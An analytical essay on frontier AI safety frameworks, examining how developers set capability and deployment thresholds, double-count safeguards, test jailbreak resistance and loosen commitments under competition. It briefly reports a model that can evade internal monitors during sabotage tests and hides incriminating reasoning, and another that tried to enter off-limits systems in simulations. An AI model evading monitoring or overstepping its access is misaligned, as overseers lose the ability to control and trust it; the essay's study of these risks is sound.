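The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) shows what is wrong with this argument by separating two kinds of threshold. An enabling capability threshold identifies an ability that could lead to extreme harm if the model were released without additional safeguards. An acceptable deployment threshold sets the conditions for releasing such a model, or training it further, with safeguards in place. OpenAI's condition is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Safeguards count only toward the deployment threshold, which concerns residual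 risk, the risk that remains after they are applied, because the capability threshold concerns the model alone.

Developers test for dangerous capabilities with the safeguards off, so a better filter doesn't affect the results and isn't a reason to move the capability threshold. The filter matters when the developer decides whether to release the model.

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, did not clearly separate a model's capabilities from its safeguards. It scored each model's risk before and after safeguards, and OpenAI could release a model only if the second score was "medium" or below. A better filter could therefore lower a model's score from high to medium. In 2025 OpenAI abandoned what it called the "flawed approach" of rerunning capability tests on the safeguarded model and began to assess the safeguards themselves.

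### Counting a filter twice

In the invented example, the developer tolerates 0.002 added attacks a year and its filters stop 90% of assisted attempts. The added risk depends on how often attackers succeed with the model's help:

| Success rate with the model | Added attacks a year without filters | Added attacks a year with filters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| 0.06% | 0.01 | 0.001 |
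| 0.11% | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 1.01% | 0.2 | 0.02 |

Without filters, the risk reaches the tolerated level at a success rate of 0.02%, so the capability threshold belongs there. With filters, the developer can release models with success rates up to 0.11%. If the filters improve enough to stop 95% of attempts, that limit rises to 0.21%, because 20 × 0.20% × 5% is also 0.002. Better safeguards therefore let the developer release more capable models without changing the capability threshold.

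Suppose the developer raises the capability threshold to 0.11% anyway, reasoning that its filters make such models safe. A model at 0.10% is now below the threshold, so the framework no longer requires filters for it. If the developer drops them to save money or please customers, the model adds 20 × 0.09%, or 0.018 attacks a year, which is nine times the tolerated level.

The developer can go wrong even if it keeps the filters. It has decided that a model with a 0.11% success rate is safe, and it may reason that because the filters stop 90% of attempts, a model with ten times the uplift is safe too. That model has a success rate of 1.01%, and with filters it adds 0.02 attacks a year, ten times the tolerated level. The model at 0.11% was safe only because of the filters, so the developer has counted the same 90% reduction twice, once to raise the threshold and again to approve the release.

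A threshold that all the developer's models have passed is still worth keeping alongside a higher one, because the lower threshold requires the developer to filter those models.

Safeguards that work on one model may also work less well on the next, and a capability threshold has to apply to both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resists attempts to get around its refusals much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but is harder to monitor. It is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning and can sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers ask it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. Even so, a developer that had raised a threshold because its monitors worked well on Sol would have had to reconsider that decision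 for Astra.

### Defences that protect everyone

The case for raising a threshold is stronger when the defence doesn't depend on the developer. Companies that make DNA to order can screen the orders for dangerous sequences, and software makers can fix flaws before criminals exploit them. If a defence like this lasts and works against every attacker, whichever model they use, the same capability becomes less dangerous.

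Suppose better screening stops 80% of the biological attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, with or without AI. In the example, the success rate without AI falls from 0.01% to 0.002%, and the rate with the model falls from 0.06% to 0.012%. The model now adds 20 × 0.01%, or 0.002 successful attacks a year, even without filters. This equals the tolerated level, so the developer could raise the capability threshold to this model's level without counting any protection twice.

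Doing so might still be wrong, because the tolerated level is only a maximum. If an attack kills 100,000 people, filters on this model would prevent 180 deaths a year, and in the example they cause nine. Screening would have to stop 99% of attacks before the filters prevented only as many deaths as they caused.

The calculation also holds only if the model doesn't help attackers get past the screening. If screening stops 80% of unaided attacks but only 40% of assisted ones, the success rates are 0.002% for unaided attacks and 0.036% for assisted ones, and the model adds 0.0068 attacks a year, more than three times the tolerated level. A developer that cites a defence like this should have evidence that it works against people using a capable model. The developer should also know how many suppliers have adopted the defence, since attackers can order from one that hasn't.

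The Frontier Model Forum counts both safeguards and "societal resilience" towards the deployment threshold. That is the cautious choice, because screening programmes can lose their funding and new software brings new flaws. But there is a case for letting lasting defences affect the capability threshold too. OpenAI explains its Critical threshold for biological weapons partly by citing the "few available societal safeguards" against a dangerous new pathogen. If that changed, OpenAI would have a good reason to reconsider the threshold.

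Better defences against hacking may raise the threshold without anyone rewriting it. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks refers to "hardened" (well-protected) systems. As owners strengthen these systems, a model needs more skill to break in, and therefore to meet the threshold. A developer that also raised the threshold in writing because defences had improved would be counting that improvement twice.

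If somebody steals a model's weights, or the developer publishes them, people can run a copy without the developer's filter. In the example, a leak that gave every attacker a copy would increase the added risk from 0.001 to 0.01 attacks a year. If *q* is the probability that such a leak has happened, the average risk is 0.001 + 0.009 × *q*, which exceeds the tolerated level once *q* is above about 11%. Nobody can recall leaked weights, so *q* accumulates over time, and a 2% chance of a leak each year pushes it past 11% in the sixth year. A developer that relies on its filters therefore also needs evidence that its security can keep the weights from leaking.

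### Evidence that a safeguard works

Developers have to show that their safeguards stop as many attempts as they claim, whatever they use the figure for. OpenAI's framework lists possible evidence, such as how often expert testers with given resources get past the safeguards, what people find when OpenAI offers rewards for jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards), how many turn up in real use, and how quickly OpenAI fixes them. OpenAI commits to outside testing only where it thinks the model warrants it and good testers are available.

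The simplest measure is a refusal rate. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol, so the failure rate fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. But an attacker can try more than once. If each try had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 tries would succeed at least once 83% of the time (1 − 0.915²⁰).

This means a developer can't use the share of requests a model refuses as the formula's value for the share of attacks its safeguards stop. But this isn't an estimate of how often Astra fails in practice, because a real attacker's tries are not independent, other safeguards may catch what the model lets through, and OpenAI can ban people who keep trying.

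Astra's system card includes a more useful test, in which automated attackers adapt to the model's answers over several turns. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attacks, so a larger *n* makes the test harder. OpenAI found that Astra did better than earlier models. It also made sure these attackers were quite different from the ones used in training, since the model might otherwise have learned to resist only familiar attacks. The test covers the model's own refusals, without the classifiers that protect it in normal use.

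Even if a model never fails in *n* tests, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n*. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face breach, Sol tried to get into off-limits systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added to it that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

Filters also protect only where they are switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 contractors had access to Claude without Anthropic's biological filters. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging, so nobody reviewed the conversations that the filters would have flagged. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the outside vendors that vetted these workers. In the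 invented example, if a tenth of attackers had unfiltered access, filters that stop 90% of the others would stop only 81% of all attackers. The added risk would nearly double, from 0.001 to 0.0019 attacks a year, and tests of the filters themselves would not reveal the increase.

### Anthropic's automated attacker

In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building, by January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match or exceed all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. The programme pays outsiders to find ways past Anthropic's safeguards and has had hundreds of participants. The goal applied to the classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons.

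On October 19, Anthropic announced that it had succeeded. According to its *Previous goals* (2026), the company compared an automated system with the bounties it had run against its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. The comparison covered 24 combinations of eight bounty questions and three generations of classifiers. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

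The announcement is good news about testing, but it doesn't show that the classifiers are strong. It compares two ways of attacking them and doesn't report how often they blocked attacks. A better attacker may have found more serious weaknesses, which Anthropic can then fix. To show that its safeguards had improved, Anthropic could run the same attacker against the old and new classifiers and publish how often the attacker got through each. It could also publish results from attackers it had not used to develop the classifiers.

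The claim also needs outside checking. Anthropic judged its own result and has promised a fuller account. The 24 combinations reuse eight questions, so they are not independent trials, and the reported comparison covers only biological weapons, although the goal also mentioned chemical ones. The system had to beat the best of many people's submissions for each combination, which is a demanding test, but this comparison may miss the variety of attacks that a crowd produces.

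Even verified evidence that safeguards work would be a poor reason to raise a capability threshold. Anthropic (2026) writes in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers" because attackers keep adapting. The evidence could support releasing a particular model with particular classifiers, a decision Anthropic can revisit if someone finds a way past them.

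### What OpenAI did when Astra crossed the line

OpenAI had to apply both kinds of threshold to Astra. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the model had reached its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. On September 1, it concluded that Astra had reached it. The model had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen that test's answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra again did much better than Sol. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system.

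OpenAI kept the threshold unchanged, and its announcement repeats both conditions from the April 2025 framework almost word for word. It argued that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk enough for release, and it limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. Astra went on general release two days later with those limits. Developers should use better safeguards this way, to justify a release and not a higher threshold, because the public can then see that the model is dangerous without the safeguards and ask whether they are good enough.

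The consequences of crossing the threshold are less clear. The framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In the same document, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. In May 2026, about ten weeks before the first warning about Astra, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

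OpenAI slowed development considerably but did not stop it entirely. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned run on hold. Many other Astra workloads also stopped until they met new security requirements, but some training and testing that already met them continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, four days before it declared that Astra had crossed the threshold.

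OpenAI can defend this in two ways. Until September 1 it had said only that Astra *might* be Critical, so the duty to halt may not yet have applied. The duty also lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, which it may have done in August by setting the new security requirements. The September announcement does state what safeguards for a model like Astra must achieve, such as preventing attackers from using it to exploit unknown flaws in critical systems.

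But the framework also required extra safeguards during development for models that OpenAI merely forecast would become Critical, so OpenAI was supposed to prepare before it was certain. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a Critical standard as such, or the promised update to the framework, before releasing Astra. An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI met the condition for resuming development or replaced it with a looser one. The wording of the threshold stayed the same, but the consequence of reaching it changed from a halt to restrictions that OpenAI worked out as it went along. If OpenAI considers those restrictions its Critical standard, it should publish them as one, so that people can hold the next model to it.

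Since then OpenAI has moved towards making a more formal case for its safeguards. Its September 28 paper, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though OpenAI was still working on a framework for this. In November OpenAI said that models had to pass a safety review before each new stage of development, and that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Safeguards can justify releasing a model only if the developer is willing to hold it back when they are inadequate, as OpenAI did here.

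People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI also wants an industry-wide cap on how far AI may surpass human abilities, to be adjusted as confidence in safety techniques grows. Adjusting the cap this way doesn't count safeguards twice, because the cap limits development with safeguards in place. Being below it would not mean that a model was safe without them.

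Capability and safeguards would both be hard to measure. OpenAI suggests basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but outsiders can't verify its figures because they come from its internal code. For safeguards, it wants the first limit to depend on how well developers can monitor their models. By that standard, the system card's finding that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol would be a reason to keep the limit where it is, even though Astra refuses harmful requests more often.

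## Competitors, cost and feasibility as reasons for revision

A developer may want to loosen its commitments even when it finds that a model is as dangerous as expected and it has no new safeguards. It may argue that rivals will release such models anyway, that it can't build the required safeguards alone, or that nobody can tell whether the model has crossed the threshold. Any of these claims may be true, but none is evidence about what an attacker could do with the model.

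### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels." Version 3.0 dropped that pledge. GovAI points out that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. But stricter requirements for future models, such as security that could stop a state from stealing the weights, became recommendations for the whole industry.

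The old pledge always had an exception, which GovAI traces through the versions. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic widened it to cover any rival that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic could lower its own safeguards while pressing the US government to regulate.

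Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic begins with looser requirements than before and tightens them if rivals tighten theirs or if it has a clear lead. It used to begin with strict requirements that it could relax if rivals were careless. The change matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing, which it expects to happen in many cases, because the looser requirements then stay in place instead of the strict ones.

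### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. The danger to the public depends on what every developer does, so if one paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes in the policy that "this situation has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

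In its announcement, Anthropic also said that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company could hardly meet the higher requirements alone. It could have defined those requirements loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would go against the spirit of the policy.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it partly on the ground that the old policy created strong pressure to find that a model hadn't crossed a high threshold, because declaring that it had could have forced a pause. He felt this pressure but doesn't think it led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. He also argues that companies should revise commitments that turn out to be mistakes, and that critics should judge the new version on its merits.

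These reasons need different kinds of support:

| Reason | What kind of claim it is | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A rival has released an equally dangerous model | Evidence about the danger that one more model adds | Tests showing that attackers can get the same help from the rival's model |
| Rivals will go ahead if one developer pauses | A claim about consequences for the world | What rivals did during earlier pauses |
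| Governments won't act on ambiguous evidence | A claim about consequences for the world | How governments responded to earlier warnings |
| One company can't build the safeguards alone | A change in tolerated risk, if the company goes ahead anyway | Outside estimates of the cost and time |
| The threshold is hard to measure | A change in tolerated risk, if the company treats doubt as permission | Evidence that a replacement is clearer and equally strict |
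| Strict rules tempt a company to understate danger | A claim about consequences, starting with the company's own conduct | More candid reports after the rules change |

Only the reason in the first row is evidence about danger, and Anthropic did not rely on it in February. It claimed that unilaterally insisting on state-proof security for a model that could automate research would do more harm than good, not that such security had become less important.

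### Would a pause make the world less safe?

GovAI and Karnofsky disagree about what a pause would achieve. GovAI thinks it would credibly signal that the risks are serious and could push others to act. Karnofsky expects that, in the present climate, a company that paused on ambiguous evidence would look alarmist and encourage its competitors. Both are predicting how other people would react, and neither offers much data.

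OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 and acknowledged a competitive disadvantage, according to People Matters. In November, Anthropic delayed early training of its next model by six weeks and stopped the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but says developers need to slow down.

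So a leading company can wait for weeks without its rivals' agreement. Karnofsky had in mind a pause that might last years, so this doesn't refute Anthropic's argument. But it suggests that Anthropic could have kept a smaller promise, such as a fixed delay for any model whose safeguards were not ready. GovAI similarly says that Anthropic could have committed unconditionally to minimum spending on its safety goals or to board approval before releasing models above a certain level.

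A company that blames a collective action problem should also be trying to solve it. GovAI wrote in early 2026 that Anthropic's efforts on regulation seemed to fall short of what its own argument implied. In October, Anthropic promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by mid-January, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). In November, Amodei outlined legislation that would include mandatory testing and speed limits on AI that improves itself. These steps make the February argument more believable, but it is still convenient for a company that earns money by going ahead.

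### Safeguards that one company can't build

If a model's risk exceeds the tolerated level even with the best filters available, the fact that nobody can build better ones doesn't lower that risk. The developer can hold the model back or accept the higher risk, and it should say which it has chosen.

"Infeasible" can also mean several things. Anthropic quoted a report by RAND, a US research institute, which found that its highest security standard, SL5, is "currently not possible." SL5 is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations. But the standard that GovAI identifies as having moved from Anthropic's commitments to its recommendations is the one below it, SL4. The quotation doesn't show that SL4 is impossible. (Anthropic had left its own highest levels largely undefined, so some of them might have needed SL5.)

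Karnofsky gives a more precise explanation. He sees no plausible way to reach this kind of security within about two years without pausing development or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be much the same. On this account, a company could make much more progress on the safeguards if it stopped building more capable models. The infeasibility argument therefore reduces to the competitor argument, because the safeguards are out of reach only for a company that has to keep pace with its competitors.

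### Thresholds that are hard to measure

If a threshold is hard to measure, that is a good reason to reword it, but not to make it less strict. Anthropic at first responded with more caution when it found it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could automate entry-level research. On February 10, 2026, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage people's work. It had already promised such reports for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

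Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold. If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks from the model's own goals to acceptable levels. GovAI notes that Anthropic no longer promises this, though the new Risk Reports may include some of the same analysis. Anthropic still studies these risks under its newer sabotage threshold.

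The argument about distorted judgment is easier to test. If it is right, Anthropic should admit to meeting thresholds more often once doing so has milder consequences. In November, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met its automated-research threshold. By then, meeting it no longer required a pause. This fits the prediction, but companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors, so the softer policy may have had nothing to do with the admission. An admission that triggers fewer safeguards is also less useful to the public.

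### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

GovAI reports complaints that Anthropic made its pledge look more binding than it was. Most of the policy read like a firm commitment, and the exception was in a footnote. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Others reply that the pledge was stronger than Anthropic now suggests.

GovAI at first reacted negatively but came to a more favourable view. It considered three options for Anthropic. The company could have kept the pledge and paused when necessary, but by its own account it would then have fallen behind. It could have kept the pledge and used the exception, but that would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk. Or it could drop the pledge and explain why. GovAI thought this was best because it preferred honesty about constraints to a commitment the company won't keep.

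That conclusion depends on a guess that Anthropic would not have paused. GovAI says the change worried it less than it worried others partly because it already thought a pause unlikely. Someone who thought the pledge had even a modest chance of holding would consider its removal a more serious loss. GovAI also fears that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports that came with them.

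### When a rival's model really does lower the risk

Suppose that in the invented example another company publishes the weights of an equally capable model, and anyone can run it without filters. Attackers who use it succeed 0.06% of the time, so the developer's own model would not improve their chances. Filters on the developer's model would then save no lives, but would still cause nine deaths a year by delaying medical research. The developer would have a good case for removing the filters.

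The developer would not have a case for raising the capability threshold. The ability is as dangerous as before, and the public now faces 0.01 additional attacks a year from the published model. Raising the threshold would mean treating the ability as less dangerous just when more people could misuse it.

The argument also requires that the two models help attackers equally, which general test scores don't establish. The same attackers must be able to get the rival's model, and its safeguards must be missing or easy to remove. If the rival hosts the model on its own servers, it can add filters later, and the developer's unfiltered model would become the easiest to misuse.

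A forecast that a rival will catch up is much weaker evidence than a release. If the developer expects an equal model in six months and drops its filters today, it adds 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005 attacks, before that model arrives, which is two and a half times what it tolerates in a year. The rival might also be delayed, or cite the developer's decision as a reason to drop its own filters.

### Ten developers with the same argument

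Even when each developer is right about its own share, the total can be intolerable. Suppose ten developers sell equally capable models without filters, and the 20 groups of attackers divide evenly among them. Two groups use each model, so each developer accounts for

*2 × 0.05% = 0.001 added attacks a year*

Each of the ten developers adds 0.001 attacks a year, half the tolerated level of 0.002. Each can also correctly say that its own filters would prevent fewer attacks than that, because blocked groups would switch to another model. But together the ten add 0.01 attacks a year, five times the tolerated level. If all ten installed filters that stop 90% of attempts, the total would fall to 0.001, assuming that a group blocked by one filter can't get past the others.

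The developers could instead divide the tolerated level among themselves, which gives each a limit of 0.0002. An unfiltered model is at five times that limit, while a filtered one is within it at 0.0001. But a developer that adopts this rule alone barely changes the total. Anthropic's argument is correct on this point only, and the point supports its recommendation that third parties should judge the safety case of every leading developer.

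### OpenAI's competitor provision

Under a provision added to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires for a kind of risk if another developer creates or releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

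The provision does not change the capability thresholds, so a model that reaches High would still be classified as High. It also applies only if the rival's model already exists, whereas Anthropic's 2024 exception covered a rival that was merely on track to pass a threshold.

The provision's weakness is that several developers could each satisfy its conditions while together raising the total risk. Suppose one of ten developers has no filters, and the other nine weaken theirs so that they stop 10% of attempts instead of 90%. All nine remain more protective than the first. Each adds only 0.0008 attacks a year, which it might not consider a meaningful increase, but the total rises from 0.0019 to about 0.009. A stronger provision would limit how far safeguards can fall, whatever the least careful developer does.

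The provision still seems to be in force, since OpenAI applied the existing framework to Astra in September and has apparently not yet published the rewritten one. OpenAI did not cite rivals' actions when it defended Astra's release. In November it proposed shared standards, which People Matters describes as a way to avoid putting careful developers at a disadvantage. Such standards would reduce the need for the provision. The rewritten framework will show whether OpenAI keeps the provision, and under what conditions.

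### Anthropic's rules for comparisons with rivals

Anthropic's current policy allows the company to defend a decision partly by comparing its models with others. But the company must acknowledge in its Risk Reports when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers.

If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on a comparison with competitors in deciding to go ahead, it must describe what it knows about their models and safeguards, how this affected its assessment, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report, not just the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

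These are useful checks, but the policy doesn't specify who decides whether a comparison played a "major role". The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls about interpretation, and is one of the two people whose authority the rule limits. The rule also covers only decisions about models, not changes to the policy. Anthropic needs the trust's approval to go ahead with a model on the grounds that rivals are just as dangerous, but only has to consult the trust to raise a threshold for the same reason.

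### What a developer should say

A developer that loosens a commitment because of competition or cost should leave the capability threshold where it is and state that it is accepting more risk. In the invented example, the announcement might read: "We still think this model would add 0.01 attacks a year without safeguards. The safeguards we can afford reduce that to 0.005. This is above our previous limit of 0.002, but we are going ahead because we expect a less careful company to take our place if we don't."

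Readers could then ask why better safeguards cost too much, who the less careful company is, and whether 0.005 is acceptable to the people who would bear the risk. If the developer raised the threshold instead, readers would argue about biology or hacking, even though nothing had changed in either field.

Anthropic met much of this standard in February. It admitted that competition was its main reason, and it kept its stricter requirements in writing as recommendations, so anyone can compare them with what it does. But its announcement didn't estimate how much extra risk the company was prepared to accept. GovAI also found no explanation in the new policy for the removal of references to radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and the collective action problem doesn't explain that change.

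The developer should also announce what would end the exception. If it lowers its safeguards because one rival has none, it should commit to restoring them within a set time after that rival adds its own. Anthropic makes a similar commitment for models past its automated-research threshold. Once it has strong evidence that all its competitors can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match their overall reduction of risk, delaying its own models if necessary. One careless competitor would keep that promise from taking effect, so Anthropic should also say what it will do if all but one become careful.

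## Evidence independent of the developer

A developer that wants to change a threshold usually runs the studies, picks the results to publish and approves the change itself. Outsiders can improve on this by producing new evidence, checking what the developer left out, or using methods that would fail for different reasons than the developer's. An outside study may do only one of these.

A survey at Anthropic illustrates all of them. For its February 2026 Risk Report, the company had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. The model scored too high on most automated tests for them to settle the question, so Anthropic relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the survey in detail.

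Anthropic wrote the questions, and an outsider with no stake in the result might have worded them differently. The most reassuring answer available was that the model had less than a 50% chance of being able to do the job within three months, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% had to choose the same answer as one who thought it was 49%. The table containing this question asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

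Anthropic also messaged only the five employees whose initial answers implied more risk, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It did not question the others, who might have misread the survey in the opposite direction. METR saw only summaries of the follow-ups and found no sign of strong pressure, but it learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

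METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report's evidence was not enough to show this. It relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

### When five studies are worth less than two

Colleagues who use the same model for similar work may all overlook the same thing, and asking more of them won't reveal it. Suppose that *k* studies are equally precise and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. If one study has a variance (a measure of its random error) of σ², the average of all *k* has a variance of

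σ² × (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) ÷ *k*

The average of *n* fully independent studies has a variance of σ² ÷ *n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent studies that the *k* are worth:

*n* = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

Five studies whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide as much evidence as about 1.7 independent studies (5 ÷ 3). Sixteen survey answers with the same correlation are equivalent to about 1.9 independent answers, and even a thousand would be equivalent to fewer than two. Adding a sixth study of the same kind to the five would raise their total only from 1.67 to 1.71, while adding one whose errors were unrelated to theirs would raise it to 2.67.

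In the worked example, the developer needed evidence of 25 to 1 before it could drop its safeguards, and one reassuring trial supplied 4.75 to 1. Five independent trials would supply 4.75⁵, or about 2,400 to 1. If the five are worth only 1.67 trials, they supply roughly 4.75^1.67, or 13 to 1, which is not enough. (This is approximate, because the formula concerns averages and those trials had yes-or-no results.)

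Researchers have run too few uplift studies to measure how correlated their errors are, so readers have to check what the studies have in common. Trials by five universities could all recruit undergraduates and use the same proxy task, and would then all miss the same danger.

An outside organisation can also rely on the developer's data. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR measured this with Anthropic's version of a public index of AI capabilities. If that version overstates recent progress, METR's estimate and Anthropic's will both be too high. METR's work is therefore a good check on how Anthropic interprets its figures but a weaker one on the figures themselves.

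### Choosing two results out of ten

Suppose a developer has ten independent trials of a model that really does help attackers, and each has a 20% chance of missing the effect. The chance that at least two miss it is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ = 62%

The developer can then cite those two trials, accurately described, to support raising its threshold. A reader who thinks they are the only trials will multiply 4.75 by 4.75 and conclude that the evidence favours the model being harmless by about 23 to 1.

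If a reader knows that ten trials were run and the developer cites two that found no uplift, those two are weak evidence that the model is harmless. The developer would almost certainly have at least two such results to cite if the model is harmless, but would also have a 62% chance of having them if it is dangerous. Together, the two trials therefore favor harmlessness by only about 1.6 to 1. If the other eight trials found uplift, each of them favors danger by 16 to 1.

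A developer can cite two favourable results from ten university studies as easily as from ten of its own, so outside authorship doesn't prevent selective citation. Readers need a list of every relevant study that the developer ran, paid for or knew about. Outsiders can compile the published studies, but only someone with access to the developer's records can check for unpublished ones.

### What outsiders can see

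Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, test models and products under voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits CAISI with finding two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. The collaborations also included tests of safeguards against biological misuse. Such tests can show that a safeguard is weak, but they don't establish how capable a model must be before it needs safeguards.

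METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) compares Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR used its own tests and information from the companies to judge whether AI agents inside them could start running without human knowledge or permission. It designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a company is about to release a model. This makes it useful for revising thresholds, because a developer has less control over when the evidence arrives.

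Laboratory trials such as the one in Boston provide outside evidence about biology, but they too need developers' cooperation to give volunteers models without the usual filters.

All these sources have limits that more independence would not remove. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the settings tested.

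### What the September pledges produced

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same.

The first evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work, and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's rules for reviewers of its Risk Reports exclude organisations with a financial interest in the company, a standard Accenture might not meet.

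Anthropic's arrangement with METR is stronger. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have offices at Anthropic and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public. However, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

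OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of whether models behave as intended. Apollo will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

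Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI approves many of the team members and chooses which OpenAI staff some members can interview. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. For example, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

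Employees must also feel free to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, interviews will be less informative if other employees come to believe that how they talk to evaluators could get them dismissed.

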